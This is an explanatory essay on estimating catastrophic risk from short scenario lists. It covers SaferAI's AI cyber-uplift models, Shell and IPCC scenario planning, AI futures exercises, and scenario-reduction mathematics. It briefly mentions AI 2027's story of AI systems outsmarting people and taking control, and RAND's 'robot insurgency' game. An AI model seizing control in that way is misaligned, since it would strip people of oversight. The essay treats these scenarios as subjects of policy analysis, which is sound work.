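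Murray and colleagues also counted only economic harm, although they note that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. Measuring how much risk all these choices left out would require auditing the discarded combinations.

### Nine experts and five imitations

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made estimates for only the fifth scenario, ransomware against small firms. For that scenario alone, each expert gave 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

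A little evidence suggests that such checks work. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues describe falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But they tested only one person, and planted errors may be easier to spot than unintentional ones.

The human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The humans' estimates also had a heavier tail. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but if the humans were, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, especially in the tail. *Scalable Delphi*, a 2026 paper, proposes a more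 rigorous framework for evaluating simulated expert panels.

The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The estimates were significantly higher again for a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks. The two decreases are harder to interpret. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause.

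Suppose that without AI, an attack causes between $1 million and $30 million in damage, and most likely $2 million. In the distribution that SaferAI uses for quantities, the mean is the minimum, plus four times the most likely value, plus the maximum, all divided by six, which gives $6.5 million here. For an attack with AI, a simulated expert might raise the most likely value to $2.5 million but narrow the range to between $1.5 million and $4 million. The mean then drops to about $2.6 million. The estimated risk falls even though the typical attack is worse, because the simulated expert has excluded the most damaging attacks.

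Even the human estimates do not give an insurer the exceedance curve or 1-in-200-year loss it needs, because the spread in SaferAI's results represents uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not variation from one year to the next. If every expert were certain that the average was $10 billion, the spread would disappear, even if nine years in ten had no losses and the tenth had $100 billion. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider comparisons more useful, for example for deciding which defences to strengthen first.

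### Newer models and other risks

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the estimates for an AI that can solve the hardest tasks are probably now a better guide than those labelled "state of the art". Once models solve every task, the benchmarks can't measure further progress. The choice of scenarios is also out of date, because SaferAI judged their realism and expected uplift based on the AI available in 2025.

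Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply SaferAI's approach with a newer measure of ability, a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. They also tried the approach on biological weapons but found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate. Murray and colleagues had hoped to extend it to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but acknowledge that a baseline without AI does not directly apply to loss of control. So far, the method has produced figures for cyberattacks but not for the other catastrophes that appear most often on short lists.

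*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in June 2026, reports estimates by 272 experts of the probability that each of 24 classes of AI risk would cause different severities of harm over five years. Because the experts assessed classes of risk rather than single scenarios, their estimates are closer to a harm distribution and can include some probability of extreme outcomes. But each expert imagined the underlying events privately, so a reader cannot check which ones they forgot.

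### Adding up the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues do not provide a single figure for the cyber risk a new AI model adds, which a regulator would like when deciding whether the model is safe to release. They often had to narrow a scenario before they could estimate it, and they say that covering much more of the risk would take many more risk models.

The nine averages are expected losses, so they could be added up even if the attacks are not independent. The sum would require dollar amounts, however, and SaferAI mainly reports ratios. For example, if AI triples a $10 billion loss and raises a $50 billion loss by a fifth, the total rises from $60 billion to $90 billion. The new total is 1.5 times the baseline, but the average of the two ratios is 2.1.

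The nine scenarios may also break Kaplan and Garrick's rule against overlap. The third scenario, in which criminals steal and sell passwords, includes the damage done by ransomware gangs who buy them. The data behind the ransomware scenarios may include some of the same victims.

If there were no overlaps and each scenario were typical of its class, the sum would cover the nine classes. Scaling it up to all cyber risk also assumes that AI changes the harm from the omitted attacks by the same proportion as the harm from the listed ones. Suppose cyberattacks cost $500 billion a year, the estimate Anterola and colleagues use, and the nine classes account for $300 billion of this. If AI adds $150 billion to those classes, scaling up in proportion gives a total increase of $250 billion.

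That figure could be too high or too low. SaferAI chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so the other $200 billion of existing losses might barely change, in which case the true increase would be close to $150 billion. But SaferAI also left out attacks that have never happened. If AI enabled a new kind of attack that cost an average of $200 billion a year, the true increase would be at least $350 billion.

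Anterola and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing the $500 billion among different kinds of attack, so the existing harm adds up to that total by design. They then sum the harm that AI adds to each kind. Most of their values are illustrative assumptions, and their method has no starting point for kinds of attack that cause no damage today.

Uncertainty is harder to add than averages. If each of the nine estimates could be off by $10 billion, their total would typically be off by about $30 billion if the errors were unrelated, but by $90 billion if they all went in the same direction. Shared errors are likely because eight of the scenarios rely on the same simulated experts. Murray and colleagues also point out that tests which understate an AI's abilities would lead to underestimates in every risk model. An exceedance curve for the total would also need the chance that several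 kinds of attack get worse in the same year, because a single new AI model could help with all of them.

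## Scenario planning, which does not aim at probabilities

SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios are hard to add up, but many scenario writers never intend to add theirs up. They write *planning scenarios*, which test plans or widen people's thinking and usually have no probability attached. Many recent scenarios about the future of AI are planning scenarios.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, began scenario planning in the 1950s. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn described several paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to persuade the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. He insisted that the paths were hypothetical, and he saw no use for probabilities. Planners at General Electric and the oil company Shell later borrowed the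 idea but dropped the sequences of events, describing only alternative states of the world at a future date. General Electric's team gave its scenarios rough probabilities, but Pierre Wack's team at Shell did not.

Wack's first attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties into four futures. Natural gas could be plentiful or scarce, and France could liberalise its oil market or leave it unchanged. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that these four futures led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". Shell's top managers could not do much with a second set of four either.

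Wack decided that the planners had to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. For example, when heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, high water will predictably reach Benares, downstream, about a week later. His team looked for similar certainties in the oil market by studying what each producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but could not usefully spend much more money, so it had little reason to keep pumping faster. The countries that needed the money had less oil. Imports by the United States, Europe and Japan were growing quickly. The team concluded that the oil price would rise steeply, although it did not know when or by how much.

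In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios. Three had a supply crisis around 1975 and differed in how governments and companies responded. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, and were meant mainly to show managers how implausible that was. One of these required three "miracles", the first of which was finding enough oil in every major region at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each region. If there were three regions and the odds were independent, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be under 3%.

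So Shell's planners did use probability to discredit a future they did not believe would happen. Wack also makes a coarse judgement about probability when he describes the crisis scenarios as the most likely outcome, and his team discarded the others the next year.

Shell asked its larger subsidiaries to test their strategies against two of the crisis scenarios, with one of the optimistic ones as a check. In 1973 the planners added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The Arab oil embargo began that October.

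The Shell story made scenario planning famous, but it is one success, told by the man responsible for it. He admits that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios. Harvard Business Review (2013) describes the planners as having foreseen that decade's crises only "to some extent". Research that ruled out some futures seems to have helped Shell most, and this differs from drawing a grid of four scenarios and preparing for all of them.

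### Why four corners are not a sample

The grid became the standard method anyway. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) says most practitioners don't know that it is only one of more than two dozen techniques. A recent example is the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which combines advances in AI with trends in workers' skills to produce four scenarios.

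The four boxes in a grid are drawn the same size but can have very different probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that AI advances quickly and a 10% chance that workers have the right skills, and the two are independent, the probabilities of the boxes range from 2% to 72%.

| | Workers ready | Workers not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 8% | 72% |
| Slow AI progress | 2% | 18% |

A reader who assigns each box a 25% probability overestimates the chance of slow progress and ready workers by a factor of more than twelve. If the two uncertainties are linked, the probabilities change again, but the grid doesn't show by how much.

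A random sample of futures would mostly fall where the probability is concentrated, but planners choose the four corners of their grid to be far apart, because contrast makes them useful for testing a plan. Planners also choose the two axes, and a danger that depends on neither will not appear in any of the four stories. For example, a grid of AI progress and workers' skills has no obvious place for an engineered pandemic.

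Each corner of the grid also contains a huge number of possible combinations of outcomes. Millett used a method at the research institute Battelle that allowed for up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes. With just two outcomes each, 24 factors have about 16.8 million combinations. A grid fixes the outcomes of two factors, which leaves about 4.2 million combinations in each corner, and the corner's story describes one of them.

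### Refusing to give a number

Planners in Wack's tradition refuse to attach probabilities to scenarios for several reasons. Managers who see one scenario marked "most likely" may plan only for that one and ignore an unlikely scenario that could ruin them. Numerical probabilities would also look more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. And teams can usually agree on which futures are plausible, but rarely on how probable they are.

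Some of these planners say that managers should consider all the scenarios equally likely. But that assigns each scenario a probability, which is 25% if there are four scenarios and they cover every possibility. It would be more consistent to say that each scenario deserves a plan regardless of its likelihood.

Millett replies that managers do not treat scenarios equally anyway. In his experience they favour the ones they find most interesting, often those that suit the company's culture or hopes. Asking for a probability makes people explain their judgement, which colleagues can then criticise. In the Battelle method, experts estimate how likely each outcome is and how much it would raise or lower the chances of the others. A computer then works out which combinations come up most often.

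Millett sold this kind of analysis for decades, and his evidence is mostly his own experience of more than 100 projects. But his recommendation is modest. He would use probabilities only where there is enough time and money and the managers are comfortable with them.

### The climate dispute

Climate scientists have publicly debated whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) describes how the four families of scenarios fit on a grid, where one axis runs from global to regional development and the other from economic to environmental priorities. The IPCC gave no scenario a probability and stated that there was no "central" or "best-guess" scenario. It called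 its six illustrative scenarios "equally sound".

Climate modellers used the scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C over the century, again without saying which part of the range was likely. The previous range had ended at 3.5°C. The IPCC (2007) later acknowledged that some combinations behind high emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per person, looked less likely than others. Governments could not tell from the new range whether 5.8°C was a serious prospect or a remote one.

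The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people had to assess how likely global warming was before combating it. He and other critics warned that if experts gave no probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Some researchers later weighted every emissions scenario equally. John Reilly and colleagues estimated a 90% range of 1.1°C to 4.5°C of warming, which made the top of the IPCC's range look improbable.

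Within weeks, two of the scenarios' authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. In later exchanges, defenders of the scenarios added that nobody could assign reliable probabilities to social and economic trends after 2050. The lead authors had agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year forecast was accepted widely enough to pass the IPCC's review.

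Nobody could check a probability for the world economy of 2090, as the authors said, but Schneider was right about the users. Schenk and Lensink found that even some of the scenarios' own authors had described one family as "dynamics as usual", although officially no scenario had that status. Without guidance, readers could treat the highest-emission scenario as business as usual. Schenk and Lensink also pointed out that incomes in several scenarios grew by more than 3% a year for a century, a rate that no country had kept up for even 50 years.

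RCP8.5, a pathway from the next generation of climate scenarios, is the best-known case. The 8.5 is the extra heating it reaches by 2100, in watts per square metre. Its developers meant it as a high-emissions case, but many studies of climate damage used it as "business as usual", in effect as a forecast. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared its successor, SSP5-8.5, with probabilistic simulations from four models of the economy and energy use, and judged it unlikely for the second half of the century. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019) asked experts and reached the conclusion in their title, *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*.

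Such a pathway is a sensible survival test for a sea wall, but a poor basis for estimating the expected cost of climate change.

### Starting from the plan

Nakicenovic later helped propose a way around the dispute. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) suggests starting with a plan, looking for the conditions in which it does badly, and only then asking how probable those conditions are.

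A rough probability is often enough to choose a policy. Suppose that a cautious climate policy costs $10bn whatever happens, and a less cautious one costs $5bn if the climate is not very sensitive to carbon dioxide and $55bn if it is. The expected costs are equal when the chance of high sensitivity is 10%. Experts who put that chance at 20% and at 60% should both choose the cautious policy, despite their disagreement about the climate. An expert who puts it at 5% should choose the other policy, so the experts need to settle only whether the chance is above or below 10%.

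In 2010, Bryant and Lempert developed *scenario discovery*, a procedure for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. The analyst runs a computer model thousands of times with different combinations of the uncertain inputs, usually drawing each value evenly from a range, and marks the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then looks for a region of input values where failures are concentrated, such as "oil below $60 a barrel and poor harvests". The usual algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice that contains few failures. The description of the remaining region becomes the scenario.

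Two measures show how good a candidate region is. Suppose a plan fails in 1,000 of 10,000 runs, and the region contains 900 runs, 700 of which are failures.

- The region captures 700 of the 1,000 failures, or 70%. Practitioners call this "coverage", but it is a share of simulated failures, not of probability or expected loss.
- Of the 900 runs in the region, 700 fail, or 78%. Practitioners call this "density". Among all the runs, only 10% fail.

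The two measures trade off against each other, because a larger region would capture more failures but also more successes. The EMA Workbench's software guide, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, has an example that follows Bryant and Lempert's work, in which 89 of 882 runs are cases of interest. The first region that the algorithm finds contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is perfect. But it misses the other 44, and describing it takes limits on six inputs, which is too many for most people to keep in mind.

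Some of those limits may also be due to chance in the particular runs. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns that the usual algorithm tends to overfit, or find patterns in chance variation. One remedy is to test each limit statistically and reject any region with a limit whose apparent usefulness could easily be due to chance.

A region found this way is a much better scenario than a corner of a grid in that it is a class with definite boundaries. It can therefore have a probability, and the analyst knows how many simulated failures lie outside it. In the worked example, 300 of the 9,100 runs outside the region are failures, a rate of 3.3%.

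The share of runs that fail is still not the chance that the plan will fail, because the analyst chose the ranges and drew evenly from them. With the same 10,000 runs and the same failure rates inside and outside the region, the plan has about a 4% chance of failing if the real chance of conditions inside the region is 1%, and about a 33% chance if it is 40%.

Scenario discovery also treats a failure that costs $1 million the same as one that costs $1 trillion, unless the analyst raises the threshold for failure. The worst failure could be among the 300 outside the region. As with the Tohoku tsunami, running the model more times cannot reveal what it leaves out. Lempert and colleagues accept this and say that a critical reviewer should always ask which plausible models, input values and strategies the analysts neglected.

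### AI scenarios since 2025

Four AI exercises show what happens to planning scenarios once other people use them. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group now called the AI Futures Project, tells one detailed story in which AI systems outsmart people and take control. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in July 2026 by GO-Science, the British government's science office, presents five. RAND has run a series of crisis games, including one about a "robot insurgency".

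| Exercise | Purpose | Likelihood | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | To work through one path that its lead author thought likely | Dates with probabilities, published separately | Newspapers reported it as a confident prediction |
| OECD trajectories | To give policymakers a baseline for analysing AI's effects | Presents all four as plausible | Contributed to an international report on AI safety |
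| *AI Scenarios 2030* | To test policies | "Not predictions" | Intended as a common baseline for the whole government |
| RAND games | To find out what the US government would need in a crisis | The crisis is a premise of the game | Officials and experts played them |

*AI 2027* did much of what Schneider had asked for and was still misread. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for the explosion in AI abilities from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying.

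The most likely year can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12%, 2030 10% and all later years together 43%, with no single later year above 5%. The mode is 2027, but it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median falls in 2030.

The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had treated the scenario as a confident forecast and had compared its most likely year, 2027, with newer medians. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's January 2026 median, the end of 2030, suggests a delay of more than three years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. His co-author Eli Lifland's median had been 2031 from the start. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the team as "backpedaling" on a prediction. By the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*,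 the team's expected dates had become slightly earlier again.

Publishing probabilities in a separate document evidently does not stop readers from taking a scenario with a year in its title as a confident prediction. The team has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword, where readers are more likely to see it.

The British scenarios could cause the opposite problem. GO-Science says they are not predictions and that the future may combine elements of all five. It also hopes the whole government will use them as a "shared baseline", which would make them reference scenarios. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that they range from slower progress than expected to a take-off with large economic effects. Sharing them makes departments' plans easier to compare, but if all departments test their plans against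 the same five futures, they may all miss a possibility that none of the five covers. Lalonde's insurers had a similar problem when they managed around the named disasters.

Scenarios also spread from one document to another. The OECD notes in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that its trajectories contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) then based crisis exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France on that report (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, drew on work by RAND, Shell and the IPCC for its five AI scenarios. At least some of the overlap between lists therefore comes from experts reading each other's work.

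RAND's games stay closest to what planning scenarios are good for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which players act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response. The games produce lists of things to build or prepare. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

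Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. The sessions can reveal a lot about how officials disagree and what information they lack, but they provide no evidence about how often such crises will happen, because the organisers stage one in every session.

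## When a small set is mathematically enough

Insurers and regulators who estimate risk from a short list of scenarios need it to reproduce particular numbers, such as an average annual loss or a 1-in-200-year loss, whereas RAND's games do not have to match any distribution. Mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely when a few scenarios can reproduce such numbers, and the ten-event insurance catalogue is large enough to illustrate most of their results.

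### Three events in place of ten

Suppose an insurer keeps only events D ($10bn), G ($40bn) and H ($100bn) from the catalogue, at their own rates of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 a year. The table compares this set with the full catalogue and with two other three-event sets.

| Set ($bn) | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss | 1-in-500-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten events | 3.6 | 40 | 100 | 300 |
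| D, G and H at their own rates | 1.1 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| D, G and H, each representing a class | 3.9 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Three invented events | 3.6 | 40 | 100 | 300 |

At their own rates, the three events account for only 31% of the average annual loss, but they give the correct loss for two of the three return periods. The 1-in-200-year loss is only just correct, because $100bn losses occur exactly 0.005 times a year in this set. If H were even slightly rarer, the 1-in-200-year loss would drop to $40bn.

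The insurer could instead let each event represent a class. It would give D the combined rate of A to E, G that of F and G, and H that of H to J. The average annual loss is then $3.9bn, close to the true $3.6bn, but only because large errors cancel. The set overstates the losses from A to E by $1.5bn a year and those from F by $0.1bn, and it understates those from I and J by $1.3bn. In another catalogue the errors could just as easily compound. The 1-in-500-year loss is still wrong, because no event in the set costs more than $100bn.

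The last row uses three events, with losses of $40bn, $100bn and $300bn at annual rates of 0.055, 0.005 and 0.003. All four of its figures are correct, so three events can be enough to match four numbers. But choosing those rates required the full catalogue, and the set fails on any number it was not built to match. For example, it gives a 1-in-20-year loss of $40bn, when the true figure is $10bn.

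A second firm would bear the losses from the other seven events but none from D, G or H. An estimate based only on those three would show no risk for this firm, although its true average annual loss is $2.5bn and its true 1-in-200-year loss is $30bn. The same set can therefore represent one firm's risk well and miss another's entirely, even though both face the same ten events.

### Scenarios that are whole distributions

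A theorem from finance seems at first to justify short lists. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". A position that always loses more should count as riskier. Doubling a position should double its risk, and adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum. The risk of two positions held together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

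The 1-in-200-year loss does not have the last property. Imagine two independent policies, each with a 0.4% chance of costing $100 million in a year. Each has a 1-in-200-year loss of zero. But together they have a 0.8% chance of costing at least $100 million, so their joint 1-in-200-year loss is $100 million. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* points out that such measures also have the defect of ignoring how large the very largest losses are.

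Artzner and his co-authors proved that every coherent measure is a worst case over a set of "generalized scenarios":

risk = the highest average loss under any generalized scenario in the set.

Each generalized scenario is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An ordinary scenario is the special case in which one outcome has a probability of 100%.

Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes, and a regulator measures risk by averaging the worst two. Firms have different exposures, so the worst two outcomes for one firm may be harmless to another. The regulator needs a generalized scenario for every pair of outcomes, with a 50% probability on each member. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs. If a firm's losses run from $1 million to $10 million in steps of $1 million, the highest of its 45 averages is $9.5 million, which is the average of its two worst losses.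 Averaging the worst five of a hundred outcomes would take about 75 million generalized scenarios.

For a single firm with known losses, one generalized scenario is enough, and the same scenario works for every firm whose losses rank the possible outcomes in the same order. More scenarios are needed as the firms become more varied. The theorem justifies taking the worst case over a set of scenarios, but it gives no reason to expect that a few will be enough.

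Coherence does not make a measure accurate either. The largest loss among D, G and H is a coherent measure, but it is zero for the second firm.

### Shrinking a distribution that is already known

Stochastic programming is a branch of optimisation for decisions with uncertain results, such as choosing which power stations to schedule before anyone knows next week's demand. Analysts often start with more scenarios than a computer can handle. In *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003) worked out how to delete scenarios with the least loss of accuracy.

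They measure the damage by the cost of moving probability. An analyst who deletes a scenario has to give its probability to one that remains, and the cost is that probability multiplied by the distance between the two. The cheapest choice is always the nearest remaining scenario, so the total cost is

D = Σ pᵢ × (distance from scenario i to the nearest kept scenario),

summed over all the deleted scenarios.

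The same rule works with yearly rates instead of probabilities. With the difference in loss as the distance, it assigns the rates of A, B, C and E to event D, the rate of F to G, and the rates of I and J to H. These are the classes in the table above. The total error is $2.9bn a year, because overstatements and understatements now add up instead of cancelling. Keeping only event B would give an error of $3.3bn a year, so by this standard D, G and H are only slightly better than a single event.

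The best three events to keep are B, G and J, with a cost of about $1.5bn. But they give a 1-in-200-year loss of $40bn, whereas D, G and H gave the true figure of $100bn. The distance that Dupačová and colleagues use suits problems about average costs. For problems with a probability threshold, such as keeping the chance of ruin below 0.5%, *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming with respect to discrepancy distances* (Henrion, Küchler and Römisch, 2007) uses a different kind of distance. An analyst has to know how the scenarios will be used before deciding which ones are close together.

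Dupačová and colleagues tested their method on one week of electricity demand for a system with 25 thermal power units and 7 pumped-storage units. They had 729 equally likely scenarios, in which demand could be low, medium or high on each of six days. When they deleted about half of the scenarios, the error was roughly 10% of the error from using the best single scenario. With ten scenarios it was about half, and with three it was about two-thirds.

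Going from 729 scenarios to ten is a large reduction, but this was an easy case. The demand model used a full year of data and normally distributed random errors, so demand never jumped to a hundred times its usual level. Even so, three scenarios removed only a third of the error.

Finding the best subset is also hard, since there are about 10²² ways to choose ten scenarios from 729. Römisch, in *Scenario Reduction Techniques in Stochastic Programming*, notes that the task often requires fast approximate methods. One method starts with the best single scenario and keeps adding the one that most improves the subset. Another starts with the full set and keeps deleting the one that matters least.

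Scenario reduction can only compress a distribution the analyst already knows, because the formula for D includes the probability and position of every deleted scenario. SaferAI cut 560 combinations to nine without estimating a probability or a loss for the rest, so nobody can calculate D for its list. Most lists of AI catastrophes were never reduced from a longer list at all.

### More dimensions, many more scenarios

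Three levels of demand on a single day would give only three scenarios, but over six days they give 3⁶, or 729.

The same arithmetic determines how fast a list has to grow. In the general case, halving the error requires halving the typical distance between a deleted scenario and the nearest kept one. If scenarios differ along only one dimension, such as the size of an outage, that takes twice as many kept scenarios. If they also differ along a second, such as its duration, it takes four times as many, because the scenarios have to be twice as closely spaced along both. With d dimensions it takes 2ᵈ times as many, which is 32 times for five dimensions and 1,024 times for ten, so with ten dimensions a list of nine scenarios would have to grow to 9,216.

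Dimensions that barely affect the loss add little to the number of scenarios needed. If the loss depends mainly on two of ten quantities, and the analyst knows which two, quadrupling the number of scenarios is enough to halve the error.

Random sampling is another way around the problem for anyone who needs only an average and has a model to sample from. Quadrupling the number of scenarios halves the error in the average, however many dimensions there are, as long as the losses do not vary too wildly. This favours simulating 10,000 random years over laying out a grid, but it does not apply to a hand-picked list.

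Dupačová and colleagues also have to assume that similar scenarios have similar costs. That is reasonable for electricity demand but often untrue of disasters. If a levee is five metres high, a flood of 4.9 metres may do no damage and one of 5.1 metres may destroy the town. Neither flood can represent the other, even though they are close together as scenarios.

### Keeping only the tail

An analyst who cares only about extreme losses can use fewer scenarios by ignoring the differences between ordinary losses. Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2015), in *Problem-driven scenario generation*, point out that the usual methods spread scenarios evenly over the whole distribution, so few of them fall in the tail. They instead find the "risk region", the set of all outcomes that fall in the tail for at least one of the decisions under consideration. They prove that, under mild conditions, an analyst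 can merge everything outside this region into a single scenario without changing any measure that depends only on the tail.

In the catalogue, an insurer interested in losses at least as rare as 1 in 200 years can keep H, I and J and merge the other seven events into one that occurs 0.25 times a year and costs $6bn, the average of the seven. The four-event set gives the right loss for every return period of 125 years or more. It also gives the right average annual loss, although Fairbrother and colleagues warn that merging does not always preserve the average. However, it puts the 1-in-100-year loss at $6bn instead of $40bn.

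If the set also has to work for the second firm, it needs another event. That firm's 1-in-200-year loss comes from F, so the risk region must include F as well as H, I and J. Each additional firm or strategy can enlarge the region, so a regulator with many different insurers may have few events left to merge.

To build such a set, an analyst draws random outcomes from a model, keeps those inside the risk region and averages the rest into one scenario. If 5% of outcomes fall inside, collecting 100 of them takes about 2,000 draws. The resulting 101 scenarios describe the tail as well as all 2,000 would. In tests on choosing investments, this method gave better and more stable solutions than ordinary random sampling with the same number of scenarios. But the analyst still needs a probability model to draw from, and Fairbrother and colleagues say finding the risk region is difficult in general.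 They derive it for only two classes of problem.

### Searching for the worst plausible case

Bank supervisors want stress scenarios to be both severe and plausible. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, give a way to compute them. They measure a scenario's plausibility by its distance from the average outcome, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. If two economic variables usually fall together, a scenario in which both fall is more plausible than one in which they move in opposite directions. A computer then searches all the scenarios within a chosen distance for the one that most damages a particular portfolio.

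The method was tested on loans worth €1 million to borrowers who earn euros. The hand-picked scenario was a 3% fall in gross domestic product (GDP), which was 5.42 standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results for the riskier borrowers.

| Loans | Expected profit, average conditions | Expected profit, GDP falls 3% | Expected profit, worst equally plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
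| In euros | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| In Swiss francs | €16,001 | €15,950 | –€98,101 |

The hand-picked recession was a fair substitute for the worst case for the euro loans, causing about two-thirds as much damage. For the franc loans, it caused less than 0.05% of the worst-case damage. The main danger to the franc loans is a stronger franc, which makes the debts more expensive in euros and causes borrowers to default. The worst-case loss on these loans would exceed the €80,000 of capital that regulations required for them. Breuer and colleagues warn that hand-picked scenarios can create an "illusion of safety", and here a recession that looked severe would have reassured the bank about its more dangerous loans.

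Scaling up a moderate scenario can leave a bank prepared for a move in the wrong direction. For franc loans to safer borrowers, the worst case within four standard deviations was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income and left an expected profit of €13,859. Within six standard deviations, the worst case was a much stronger franc, with an expected loss of €135,203.

The number of dimensions matters in this method as well. Earlier researchers searched the region containing a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. In an example that Breuer and colleagues describe, one analyst models interest rates with 150 variables, another uses 310 for the same bonds, and the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. Fixing the distance instead of the probability removes this discrepancy, but then the region has no fixed return period. With normal distributions, 98.9% of outcomes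 fall within three standard deviations for two variables but only about 47% for ten, so a search for the "worst plausible case" could leave out more than half of all outcomes.

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues note in a related paper that the worst loss over a plausible region is a coherent risk measure. It is a good basis for a survival test because the search targets each portfolio's own weakness. But the search covers only the variables in the model and uses a distribution estimated from past data.

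Others have extended the idea from one portfolio to whole banking systems. *Stress testing with multiple scenarios* (Aikman, Angotti and Budnik, 2024) proposes testing banks against many plausible scenarios, and *Enhancing Financial Stability* (Aikman, 2024) argues that tests with a single scenario often miss the full range of risks. A "reverse" stress test starts with a bad outcome and looks for events that could cause it. The European Central Bank chose this method for geopolitical risk, according to Forvis Mazars' *The ECB will reverse stress-test banks on geopolitical risks in 2026*. A reverse test can be done without a probability distribution, but then it doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is.

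### What heavy tails change

A distribution has a heavy tail if the frequency of very large losses falls only slowly as their size increases. Event J causes ten times the loss of event H and happens one-fifth as often, so it contributes twice as much to the average loss.

A standard model of a heavy tail is the power law. Under a power law, each time the size of a loss doubles, the frequency of exceeding it falls by the same factor. The table compares two power laws with an exponential distribution, whose tail is much thinner.

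| Distribution of losses | Average loss divided by median loss | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events | Average of the worst 1 in 200, divided by the smallest of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.4 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Power law, frequency divided by 4 | 1.4 | 10% | 2 |
| Power law, frequency divided by 2.3 | 3.4 | 46% | 6 |

With the thin tail, a scenario at the threshold of the worst 1 in 200 events can reasonably stand in for all the events beyond it, but with the heaviest tail in the table, the same scenario understates the average loss beyond that threshold by a factor of six. An expert who described the median event would understate the class average by a factor of 3.4, and a list that omitted only the worst 1% of events would miss almost half the expected loss.

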